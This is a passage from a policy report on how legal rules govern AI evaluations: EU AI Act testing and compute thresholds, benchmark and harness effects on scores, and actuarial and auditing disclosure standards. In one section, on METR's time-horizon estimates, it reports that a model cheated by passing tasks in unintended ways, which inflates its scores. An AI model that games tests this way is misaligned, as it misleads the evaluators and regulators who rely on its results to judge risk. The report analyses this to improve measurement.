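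To guard against this, the code also requires that the provider foresee no materially different danger, know of no change in the model that would raise the risk, and leave a wide margin for uncertainty. The provider mostly judges for itself whether it meets these conditions, and that decision can exempt it from an outside evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe", but meeting the code's conditions does not prove that a model is comparably safe.

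The outside evaluators are a check on all this if they get enough access, information and time. The code entitles them to "adequate" amounts of each, but a provider may reasonably limit access to protect a valuable model from theft. An evaluator who has only the public version, with its safeguards on, may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are blocking it. The code has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the provider and the evaluator about whether that access is adequate.

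### The Commission's own evaluations

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the provider's information is not enough to judge whether it complies. The office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and demand access to the model, including its source code, and it can fine a provider that refuses. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

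Article 92 leaves the arrangements for such an evaluation to implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission must adopt under the main law. These must include the procedure for choosing outside experts. The arrangements will matter most when the Commission's result differs from the provider's. This could happen even if both use state-of-the-art methods, because they might allow the model a different number of attempts or give it different tools. The Act doesn't give either result automatic priority.

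The Commission expects that outside evaluators will use inconsistent methods at first, which also affects how readers should interpret early results. If one evaluator finds that a model can carry out a cyberattack and another finds that it can't, the disagreement may come entirely from how they set up their tests.

### How the procedure changed three results in 2026

Three cases from 2026 show how large these effects can be. None involved a legal test, but each raises a question that a regulator would have to answer before attaching consequences to a score.

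METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed in a way the task's designers had not intended. The estimate is higher when these attempts count as successes than when they count as failures.

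If a law applied extra duties to models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold on one estimate and above it on the other two. METR does not consider the figures robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so two of the three are outside the range it trusts. The EU code would not settle which estimate to use. It requires evaluators to prevent underperformance, but cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A single number would also hide the cheating, which is important evidence because the code covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

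The second case concerns the harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions around a model during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information in the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

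Both numbers are correct, but they suit different purposes. Ranking models requires the same harness for all of them, or the ranking will partly reflect the quality of the harnesses. To assess a risk, an evaluator needs to know what the model can do with the best support it is likely to have, and the EU's rules on elicitation point towards the higher figure. If a law named ARC-AGI-3 and a threshold of 80% but no harness, a provider could put its model on either side of the threshold by choosing the harness.

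SWE-bench Verified, which developers used to compare their models' coding ability, shows that a benchmark can itself be flawed. It consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and automated tests check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of these 138 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

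The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer could score as low as 84%. A model could do better by matching what the faulty tests expected, which is easier if it has seen the problems before. Because faulty tests lower scores and earlier exposure to the problems raises them, a reader can't tell from the score alone how far the two effects cancel out.

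OpenAI competed on SWE-bench Verified, so its view that the benchmark has lost its value deserves some caution. But Epoch AI, an independent research institute, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. A legislator looking for a respected coding test in 2025 could easily have chosen it. If a law had named it, providers bound by that law would have to keep reporting the score until legislators amended the law, even though developers can otherwise abandon a faulty benchmark in a week.

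### Fixed tests and open standards compared

China's standard fixes the form of the test and the pass mark, but each provider writes the questions for its own model, and the standard has no rule about their difficulty. Results are therefore less comparable than the precise numbers suggest, even though comparability is the usual argument for a fixed test. A model that scores 92% on difficult questions may be safer than one that scores 97% on easy ones.

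| | Chinese standard | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test questions or tasks | The provider, with a minimum number for each risk | The provider and outside evaluators |
| Who sets the pass mark | The standard | The provider, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | Optional under the 2024 document | Required, with two exceptions |
| Training on test material | No rule against it | Providers need outside evaluators' permission to train on material from their tests after release |
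| Uncertainty | No rule for the content and refusal tests | A safety margin, with no prescribed calculation |

A regulator could make results comparable by writing one secret bank of questions and putting the same ones to every model. Providers would find it harder to train for this test, though each round would reveal some questions to the companies whose models received them. The regulator would then have to replace questions regularly, which would make results from different months harder to compare. School examination boards handle a similar problem by repeating a small set of questions in successive papers. A regulator could do the same, but it would need enough expert staff to write good questions on 31 risks in every language a service supports.

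Fixed numbers have a practical advantage over the EU's open standard. An inspector can count the questions and repeat the calculation, and a small company knows when it has done enough. Under the EU's standard, a provider can spend months on an evaluation and learn only afterwards that the Commission considers its elicitation out of date. Large developers can bear that uncertainty more easily than small ones.

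Companies also help shape tests with fixed pass marks. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud company helped draft the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2025 standard. But they influenced the test once, in advance and for everyone, while a provider under the EU code makes its choices for its own model and may already have seen some results.

That flexibility is most worrying where a low score benefits the provider. A company announcing a new model wants it to look capable and will give it the best harness available, but the company has an interest in a weak result when it tests whether the model can help to build a weapon. Readers can sometimes detect this by comparing the launch announcement with the risk evaluation. If the announcement reports results with many attempts and elaborate tools, and the risk evaluation allows one attempt and no tools, the risk evaluation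 probably understates what the model can do. Such an evaluation would also be hard to reconcile with the code's rule that tests must match the expected use.

An open standard is nevertheless better for dangerous abilities, because testing methods are changing too quickly for a fixed list. A legal test of cyberattack skills written in 2023 would have missed the tools that models now use, and all models might get the same result on it. Fixed tests suit ordinary content better, since what counts as discrimination or a privacy breach changes slowly and a regulator can tolerate some failures. China's standard mostly covers that kind of content, so it is misleading to treat a pass as evidence that a model is safe in general.

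Regulators could also fix some parts of an evaluation while leaving the choice of tasks open. They could require a stated number of attempts, a confidence interval for every score, results with both a common harness and the provider's best one, and a set rule for scoring cheating. Evaluators could still use new methods. In a statement published online by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter have called for the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the field develops. These rules would fit well in that guidance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a rule requiring evaluators to score cheating both as failure and as success would have produced a range too wide to be mistaken for a precise measurement.

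## Choosing a method within the limits the law leaves

A regulator may have good reasons to prescribe a rougher method even when it knows of a better one. An evaluator who has some choice of method should know those reasons, because each justifies only part of a typical rule.

### Why a regulator may prefer a rough method

Rough methods usually take little work. The European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because many companies have to find out whether they are providers of general-purpose models. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a more direct way to identify the most capable models. It combines scores on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming exercises) into one measure of capability. This measure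 is closer to what the Act is concerned with, but the provider needs a trained model or a good forecast of its scores, while a compute estimate requires neither.

The cost of a detailed count matters for a small company near the 10²³ threshold, but much less for a company that rents 10,000 H100s for 28 days. That rental would cost about $13 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, while the count might take an engineer a few days.

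Comparability is a reason to make everyone use the same method, but not to choose a rough one, because a better method would give equally comparable results if everyone used it. Results can also be comparable without being useful, as when New York's audits compare hiring tools at a median cutoff that few employers apply.

A simple method also lets an inspector repeat the calculation, if the inspector can see the inputs. The Commission could easily check a provider's multiplication, but it would need the provider's logs to know how many synthetic samples the provider generated and threw away.

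Companies need legal certainty about their duties before they spend money, which is a reason to keep a threshold stable even after it has become somewhat wrong. That reason weakens as the threshold becomes more outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the EU's upper threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. A stable threshold also gives little certainty to a provider so close to it that the permitted 30% error covers both sides.

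The best reason for prescribing a method is probably that it leaves less room to pick a favourable result. An evaluator who chooses among several defensible methods after seeing the results can report whichever figure the client prefers. Even a mediocre prescribed method prevents this, but only for the choices it covers. For example, a New York vendor can still change its impact ratio by making the tool recommend applicants instead of scoring them.

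Only this last reason counts against publishing a better result beside the mandated one, because evaluators could report supplementary results only when they are favorable. Evaluators can largely avoid that problem by choosing the supplementary method before they see the results.

### Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk

EU law provides several ways to use a different method or correct a poor one. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk although it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must make this argument, with evidence, when it notifies the Commission.

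The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It strongly advises including any other information that bears on capability, such as the model's size, architecture and training data. It then considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and how the model compares with the most advanced models at the time. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore have a better chance of succeeding as the leading models improve. A provider can't succeed by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as proof that none exists.

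The provider keeps all its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Under the Act, a provider can also request reassessment after six months, but only for a model that the Commission itself has designated as posing systemic risk.

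This procedure corrects for the weakness of compute as a proxy, not for errors in the count. The procedure in Article 52 is for models that have met the threshold, so it doesn't help a provider that only doubts its own estimate. The article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the rebuttals it accepts or rejects, so outsiders may be unable to tell how often rebuttals have succeeded.

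### Showing that another method is good enough

The equivalence clause in Article 41, as the European Commission publishes it, requires a provider who does not follow common specifications to justify its own solution. Proving that a method is equivalent could be harder than using a good one. Suppose a specification prescribes a test for faults in a medical AI system, and the provider prefers its own. The provider could run both tests on 20 systems with known faults. If the prescribed test found 18 and the provider's found 19, the result would be encouraging, but 20 systems are too few to rule out that the provider's test is worse.

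The clause has no effect until the Commission adopts a specification. Even when standards are late, the Commission can adopt one only if it has no reason to expect a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Once it publishes the reference of a harmonised standard, it must repeal the parts of the specification that the standard covers. Article 41 lets member states, but not providers, ask for a correction to a specification they find inadequate.

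The July 2026 amendments to the Act added a different kind of equivalence clause. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, some duties for high-risk systems can be limited where other EU product laws already protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary delegated acts, so providers can't assume that complying with another product law is enough.

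### The gap analysis

Providers of general-purpose models can already use alternatives to the code of practice, and some need to. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Meta had not signed the code and X had signed only its safety and security chapter. Under *Article 53* of the Act (European Commission, online edition), each has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for whatever it did not sign.

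The Commission suggests a gap analysis for this. A useful one would state, for each measure in the code, what the provider did instead and the evidence that this was adequate. For example, a provider that allowed 10 business days for evaluations instead of the code's 20 could show that the model's scores stopped rising after the sixth day despite continued attempts to improve them. If scores were still rising on the tenth day, the provider would have found a real gap, which it could not close by arguing that its evaluators were experienced.

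The analysis should also include places where the provider does more than the code calls for. Otherwise, the comparison will cover only what is in the code, and a method will get no credit for finding a danger the code omits.

Providers can discuss an unusual method before relying on it. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Within a month of the Commission receiving those powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety, security and independent evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries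 of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues.

### Changing the rule itself

The Commission alone has two further powers. *Article 51*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires it to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Article 53 allows it to specify how providers measure and calculate certain items in their technical documentation, including computing resources and energy consumption. The stated purpose is to make that documentation comparable and verifiable.

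An act under Article 53 could make the currently optional formulas binding. But the power to adopt such an act concerns documentation, so the act might not govern the estimate that determines whether a provider must notify the Commission. If the Commission used this power without amending the guidelines to match, a provider could document one compute total for a model and notify a different one.

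The threshold is more urgent than energy reporting. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal Commission note from February 2026 made the review a priority for the year but gave energy reporting a low priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", and 10²⁵ still appears to apply in October 2026.

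The act at the top of that list entered into force on 10 August 2026. It covers how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models, how it selects independent experts and what technical access providers must give (the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). It gives providers no new way to replace a prescribed method, but it sets out how the Commission can test a provider's result against its own.

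SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend any changes. This makes an outdated threshold harder to overlook, but only the legislature can change it. The European Commission can update its threshold more easily because it doesn't need a new law, but it has no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

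### A procedure for choosing

An evaluator can work through the choice in five steps, preferably before producing any results.

1. Find out whether the method binds the person who has to use it, and which instrument contains it.
2. List the choices that the rule leaves open, such as the period the data cover or the tools a model may use, and follow best practice for each.
3. Estimate whether a better method would change the legal outcome or what a reader would conclude.
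4. If it would, check whether the law allows the better method as a replacement, and what proof it requires.
5. If the law does not allow it, apply the mandated method and add a supplementary result. If that would still mislead readers, decline the work.

The third step is often enough to decide whether to notify. For Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut and a detailed calculation both give totals far above the threshold, so the shortcut is sufficient. A rough upper limit can be enough when the total is below the threshold. If a provider's estimate is 5 × 10²⁴ and everything it left out could add at most 40%, the total can't exceed 7 × 10²⁴.

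The New York audit from the beginning of this report, in which the impact ratio was 0.92 using the median and 0.43 using the interviews, reaches the fifth step. The auditor cannot replace the median ratio, because it is binding. A better cutoff would not change whether the employer may use the tool, but it would greatly change what an applicant concludes, so the auditor should report the 0.43 as well.

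If the employer refuses to publish the second figure or any explanation of the first, and plans to advertise the 0.92 as proof that its tool treats women fairly, the auditor should decline, even though the calculation would be correct. Some professions have rules about accepting such work. Declining may lead the employer to hire someone less careful, so an auditor should first try to have the contract provide for the supplementary result, before either side knows what it will be.

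### Two permitted estimates on either side of the threshold

The choice is harder when the law permits two methods and they lead to different duties. For the earlier hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips' counters show 46% utilisation, and the hardware formula then gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures are within 30% of each other, but only the second requires the provider to notify the Commission.

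Before choosing between them, the provider should find out where the extra 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP came from. If it came from recomputation, the provider need not count it, and 9.6 × 10²⁴ is a proper estimate. If it came from long texts, the provider should count it and notify.

If the provider can't explain why the two estimates differ and trusts both methods equally, its best single estimate is about halfway between them, at 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The European Commission also says that a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, as seems true here.

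Even a well-founded estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only 4 × 10²³ FLOP below the 10²⁵ threshold. Generating one trillion tokens of attempts for reinforcement learning would use up that margin. A provider that plans such training should include it in the estimate from the start.

A provider that trains many models needs a general rule for these cases. It could fix its method before seeing the results, report both estimates, or always act on the higher one. The table gives the chance that the provider notifies, assuming that the two methods have independent errors of about 15% and that neither is systematically too high or too low. For comparison, it includes choosing the lower estimate after seeing both.

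| Rule | True compute 1.1 × 10²⁵ (should notify) | True compute 9 × 10²⁴ (need not notify) |
|---|---|---|
| Use one method, fixed in advance | 74% | 24% |
| Pick the lower estimate afterwards | 54% | 6% |
| Act on the higher estimate | 93% | 42% |

Fixing the method in advance helps prevent the provider from picking the lower figure, but it works less well for compute than for most tests. A provider knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before training, so it can calculate both estimates before committing to a method. The commitment is more effective if the provider makes it once for all its future models. The provider should still correct any real mistake it finds in the method, and record the result with and without the correction.

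Reporting both estimates gives the Commission the most information, but the provider still has to decide whether to notify. A provider that acts on the lower figure sends no notification in which to mention the higher one. It can record both in its technical documentation, but the AI Office sees that only on request. Discussing both estimates in a compliance dialogue would be more open.

Acting on the higher estimate misses the fewest models that should be in scope, but it also brings in many that should not be. In the table, it raises the chance of an unnecessary notification from 24% to 42%, and each such notification brings the Act's heaviest duties. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. At that ratio, a model at 7.1 × 10²⁴ on the lower estimate would reach 10²⁵ on the higher one, so the rule would in effect lower the threshold by almost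 30%. Legislators set the threshold at 10²⁵, and a provider or auditor has no authority to lower it for everyone else.

The rule also penalises careful work. A provider that made five independent estimates of the model at 9 × 10²⁴ would have a 75% chance of finding at least one above the threshold, so it would do better to make only one. For most providers, a better general rule is to fix the method in advance, use a second estimate as a check, and explain in writing any difference that affects the legal outcome. A provider can still act on the higher figure for a particular model, for example because early tests suggest dangerous abilities.

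## What actuaries, financial auditors and testing laboratories must disclose

When the law prescribes a method that specialists would not choose, evaluators can address the problem mainly in their reports. Three older professions already have rules for this. Actuaries, who estimate the cost of uncertain events such as deaths and accidents, often have to use interest rates or formulas set by statute. Financial auditors check accounts that companies prepare under accounting rules the auditors did not choose. Testing laboratories measure things like the lead in paint, often by a method that a customer or regulator has specified. The three professions differ on whether practitioners must disclose that a prescribed method is bad.

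### The American actuarial standard

American actuaries in every field follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (ASOP 41, 2010) when they report their work. Under section 3.4.4, a report should name whoever is responsible for each important assumption and method. If it doesn't, the actuary who issued it takes responsibility.

What an actuary must disclose about a method depends on who chose it. While drafting this rule, the Actuarial Standards Board rejected proposals from two commentators. One wanted actuaries to be responsible for every method, which the board considered impractical. The other wanted actuaries to be able to state simply that a method was not theirs and did not reflect their judgement, which the board thought would let them escape their professional responsibility too easily.

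Section 4.2 applies when the law prescribes an assumption or method. The actuary names the law, describes the assumption or method, and states that the report complies with the law. These disclosures are the same whether or not the actuary thinks the assumption or method is reasonable.

Section 4.3 covers methods chosen by someone other than the actuary, such as the client. If the method conflicts significantly with what the actuary considers reasonable, the report must disclose the conflict, who chose the method, and why that party, rather than the actuary, chose it. An actuary who could not judge the method without a lot of extra work, or was not qualified to judge it, must disclose that. If there is no significant conflict, the actuary need not comment.

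Commentators asked about an American accounting standard that made another party choose the assumptions for valuing pensions. The board answered that section 4.3 applies, because section 4.2 applies only when the law specifies the assumption itself.

An actuary who deviates from an actuarial standard for other reasons can still comply with it under section 4.4 by explaining the nature, rationale and effect of the deviation. The effect is usually the hardest part, since the actuary may have to do the calculation with and without the deviation to find out how much the result changed. Section 4.4 covers only deviations from the profession's own standards, not from a law such as New York's.

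When an official form has no room for the disclosures required by section 4.2 or 4.3, the actuary puts them in a separate document, such as a cover letter, and asks the client to pass on both together where practicable. The client can ignore that request, so a disclosure in the report itself is much safer when the form allows it.

### Disagreeing with the law

Suppose an actuary carries out the New York bias audit in which the impact ratio is 0.92 at the median and 0.43 for interviews. The employer has also told the actuary to leave out two months of records, and the actuary considers this unreasonable. Section 4.3 requires the report to disclose that disagreement. For the median, section 4.2 requires only the name of the law, a description of the calculation and a statement of compliance. The actuary could meet section 4.2 without telling readers that they can learn little from the 0.92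 about who got an interview.

The board doesn't explain why it treats the two cases differently. One possible reason is that an actuary can persuade a client to change a method but can't change a statute, and readers can look up the law themselves. This reasoning makes sense for a pension regulator who knows the statute well, but works badly for a job applicant who may never have heard of an impact ratio.

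Other parts of ASOP 41 partly fill this gap. Actuaries must consider what cautions about uncertainty to include, and disclose limits on how readers can use the findings. They must also recognise that people outside the intended audience may misinterpret a document, and take reasonable steps to present it clearly and fairly. An actuary who believed that applicants would misread the 0.92 could hardly meet these duties without disclosing the median. But compliance with these duties is harder to check than whether a report names the law, because they depend on the actuary's judgement.

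The board can close the gap in particular fields through another actuarial standard, which can require the actuary to follow the rules for a client's method even when the law prescribes the method.

The gap can widen because the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 4* (2021), which covers pensions, defines a method set by law to include one that someone picks from a range or set the law accepts. Suppose the EU's two ways of estimating compute were binding law, and an actuary reported 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the shortcut when the hardware formula gave 1.1 × 10²⁵. The shortcut would count as a method set by law, even though the law did not require anyone to choose it over the formula. It seems better for evaluators to apply section 4.2 only to what the law fixes and to treat any choice within the permitted range as their own.

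The definition has one useful exception. If a government chooses an assumption for a pension plan it sponsors, the assumption counts as another party's choice. Otherwise a state could legislate a favourable interest rate for its own plan, and the actuary would not have to object. The same conflict of interest could arise if a government agency wrote the test for an AI system it was about to use.

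### The unfinished revision

The board has been working on a new version of ASOP 41 for several years. Its second draft, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2024), keeps the rule on methods set by law almost unchanged but asks for much more when an actuary disclaims responsibility for another party's method. The actuary would have to make one of four statements:

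- The method is reasonable.
- It does not conflict significantly with what the actuary considers reasonable.
- It does conflict, in which case the actuary explains how, why the report still uses it, and how far readers can rely on the results.
- The actuary could not judge it, with the reason and the consequences for readers.

In 2010 the board rejected a suggestion that actuaries be required to state their agreement with a client's method, calling this impractical and unnecessary. Under the 2024 draft, an actuary who disclaims a client's method would have to comment on its quality. A method set by law would still need no such comment, so disclosure requirements for the two kinds of method would differ more than before.

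The board approved a third draft in December 2025 and published it on 2 March 2026. The American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026) lists an expanded discussion of disclosures among the main changes. The comments that followed show some of what is still in dispute.

Kent (2026), writing for the Academy's council on property and accident insurance, objects to letting actuaries omit disclosures from a full report when its intended users already know the background, because regulators, auditors and examiners may also read it. She also wants to delete the exception for government pension plans, or move it to a standard for that field, because terms such as "sponsors" and "political subdivision" can mean different things in different places.

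In *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026), the American Academy of Actuaries' pension committees describe valuations of retired workers' medical benefits in which a health actuary may be responsible for the assumptions about medical costs and a retirement actuary for everything else. The draft makes the signatories responsible for everything unless they disclose otherwise, and the committees want to be sure that signatories can divide responsibility this way if they disclose it. An evaluation of an AI model by a biologist and a cybersecurity expert would need the same kind of division.

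Comments on the proposed revision of ASOP 41 closed on 1 June 2026. On 20 September, the news on the Actuarial Standards Board's home page included no notice that the revision had been adopted, so the 2010 version still appeared to be in force.

### A required second figure

The pension standard requires a supplementary result as well as disclosure. To value a pension plan, an actuary works out how much money the plan would need today to pay its future benefits. The answer depends heavily on the interest rate the actuary uses. Suppose a plan owes $1 million in 20 years and has $250,000 today. If the actuary assumes that the plan's investments will earn 7% a year, the debt is worth $1,000,000 ÷ 1.07²⁰, or about $258,400 today, and the plan looks 97% funded. If the actuary instead uses the 4.5% yield on safe bonds, the same debt is worth about $414,600, and the plan is only 60% funded.

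Since February 2023, an actuary who values a plan to help set its contributions has also had to calculate and disclose a figure of the second kind, but need not do so more than once a year. The Actuarial Standards Board calls this figure the low-default-risk obligation measure. The actuary must use interest rates from safe investments, such as US Treasury bonds, whose payments roughly match the expected benefits, but may keep the valuation's other assumptions. The actuary must also explain what the figure means for the plan's funding, its contributions and the security of members' benefits.

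The second figure sometimes corrects for a choice that legislators made. Federal law lets many private employers use "stabilised" interest rates, which stay close to a 25-year average even when market rates are much lower. The board lists the unstabilised rates among those suitable for calculating the second figure. The employer can still use the stabilised rates to calculate its legal contribution, and readers also see a value that does not depend on them.

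The board says only that the second figure gives a more complete picture, not that it is the "right" one. This approach seems sensible for supplementary results in general, because an evaluator can add one without having to prove the mandated method wrong.

The same standard also covers methods of spreading pension costs over time that define a plan's debt as its assets plus any recognised shortfall. If there is no recognised shortfall, the debt equals the assets and the plan is 100% funded whatever it owes. An actuary who reports a plan's funding on that basis must therefore also calculate it by another kind of method. The hardware formula for compute has a similar problem when its utilisation figure comes from the shortcut, because its estimate then has to match the shortcut's.

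People can still disagree about what the number means when an explanation is required. NIRS (2023), the National Institute on Retirement Security, suggests reading the difference between the two pension figures as the taxpayers' expected saving from a diversified portfolio. In the example, this saving would be about $156,000, but only if the investments do well. A plan that set aside $258,400 and earned 4.5% instead of 7% would have about $623,000 when the $1 million was due.

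Four organisations, including NIRS, also produced NCPERS's *ASOP 4 Toolkit* to help public pension funds explain the new figure and prevent its misuse. More than 30 pension directors, senior staff, actuaries and communications experts took part. They were right that a reader could mistake the larger debt for a prediction, but they also had an interest in making the debt look less alarming. The standard leaves the required explanation to the actuary's professional judgement, which is better than leaving it to the fund.

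A rule like this would solve a problem with New York's bias audits. An employer that voluntarily publishes a ratio of 0.43 at its real cutoff alongside its 0.92 looks worse than a competitor that publishes only a 0.92. If every audit had to include the ratio at the real cutoff, disclosing it would not put an employer at a disadvantage.

### Colorado's test for life insurers

Colorado shows how the actuarial rules would apply to a prescribed test of AI. A 2021 state law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through outside consumer data, such as credit histories, or through algorithms that use the data. Since November 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance has required life insurers to have a system for managing this risk. In September 2023, it proposed a separate rule on testing for racial differences. That rule was still a draft when the Division extended the risk-management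 rule to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers should check its current status before relying on its details.

Life insurers generally don't ask applicants about race, so the draft prescribes a way to estimate it. The method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), combines an applicant's surname, first name and address. For each racial or ethnic group r, it uses this formula:

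P(r | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(area | r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the insurer divides each group's product by the total to get probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose there are only two groups, and half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the area. The odds are 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, which gives an 86% probability that the applicant is Black. The formula assumes that first name, surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

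The draft then requires the insurer to compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants, using a regression that controls for factors such as age and tobacco use. If the difference is statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer must investigate which variables cause it. A similar test applies to premiums, with a threshold of 5%.

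Errors in the estimated race can hide a difference that is really there. Suppose the insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 83% of Black applicants, a gap of seven points. It assigns each applicant to the most probable group. Of those it labels Black, 70% are Black and 30% are white. Of those it labels white, 5% are Black. If the mislabelled applicants are approved at the same rate as others of their own race, the insurer will measure:

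- for applicants labelled Black, 0.70 × 83% + 0.30 × 90% = 85.1%
- for applicants labelled white, 0.05 × 83% + 0.95 × 90% = 89.65%

The measured gap is 4.55 points, so the insurer can stop testing even though the true gap is well over the threshold. In this simple case the method shrinks every gap to 65% of its real size (70% minus 5%), so a true gap must reach 7.7 points before the test detects it. With real data the errors might also widen the measured gap, for example if the white applicants whom the method labels Black live in poorer areas and have lower approval rates than other white applicants.

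Suppose an insurer asks an actuary to run this test while the rule is only a draft. Because the method is not yet law, it counts as the insurer's choice. If the actuary thinks the estimates of race are too poor for the purpose, section 4.3 of ASOP 41 requires the actuary to disclose in the report that the method conflicts with their judgment. Once the Division adopts the rule, section 4.2 applies instead, and the actuary need only name the regulation, describe the method and state that the report complies. Adoption would make the method more influential while reducing what the actuary has to disclose about its faults.

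The profession could prevent this through ASOP 12, its standard on how insurers sort people into risk groups. The Actuarial Standards Board still listed a revision of that standard as a draft in June 2026, and could use the final version to require actuaries to disclose disagreement with a method set by law, as ASOP 41 allows. An estimate of how often the method mislabels people would help even more, and the insurer could produce one by asking a sample of customers to state their race voluntarily.

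The actuary would also depend on the insurer for names, addresses and decisions. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD) advises that actuaries may rely on other people's data if they properly disclose that reliance. They must check whether the data are reasonable, but they don't have to audit them in full. For example, if the data showed a 100% approval rate in one month, the actuary would need to ask the insurer about it.

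### When financial auditors must refuse

Financial auditors must deal with a poor method before they accept the work. The rules are in paragraphs 18 to 21 of International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 210, *Agreeing the Terms of Audit Engagements*, which many countries have adopted. An auditor must decide whether the "financial reporting framework", the set of accounting rules behind the accounts, is acceptable. If it isn't, the auditor must normally decline the work.

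Paragraph 19 makes an exception for accounting rules that would be unacceptable if the law did not prescribe them. For example, a bank might have lent $100 million and expect to get back only $60 million, in a country where a law passed to protect banks in a crisis lets them show such loans at full value for three years. The auditor may accept the audit only if the bank's managers agree to add whatever information is needed to stop the accounts from misleading readers, such as the $60 million estimate. The contract must also provide that the audit report will include an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which directs readers to that information without changing the auditor's opinion.

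The third condition is that the auditor's opinion must leave out the usual phrases "give a true and fair view" and "present fairly" unless the law requires them. The auditor can still say that the bank has followed the prescribed rules, but this is much less reassuring than saying that the accounts fairly present its position.

Sometimes the managers refuse these conditions but the law obliges the auditor to do the audit anyway. Paragraph 20 then requires the auditor to assess how the misleading accounts affect the audit report, and to refer to the problem in the terms of the engagement.

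Paragraph 18 covers a milder conflict, between a recognised accounting standard and an additional legal requirement. The auditor and the managers must agree either to meet the extra requirement through additional disclosures or to change how the accounts describe the rules they follow. If neither is possible, the auditor must consider modifying the opinion.

The law may also prescribe the wording of the audit report. Under paragraph 21, the auditor must consider whether that wording could make readers misunderstand how much assurance the audit gives, and whether an extra explanation would prevent this. If no explanation would be enough, the auditor must refuse the work unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. An auditor who accepts for that reason can't claim to have followed the international standards.

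These rules are stricter than the actuarial ones because the client must accept the extra disclosure before the work begins. But auditors seldom need them. ISA 210 lets an auditor presume that legally prescribed accounting rules are acceptable unless something suggests otherwise, so an auditor can accept a weak rule without comment if nobody questions it.

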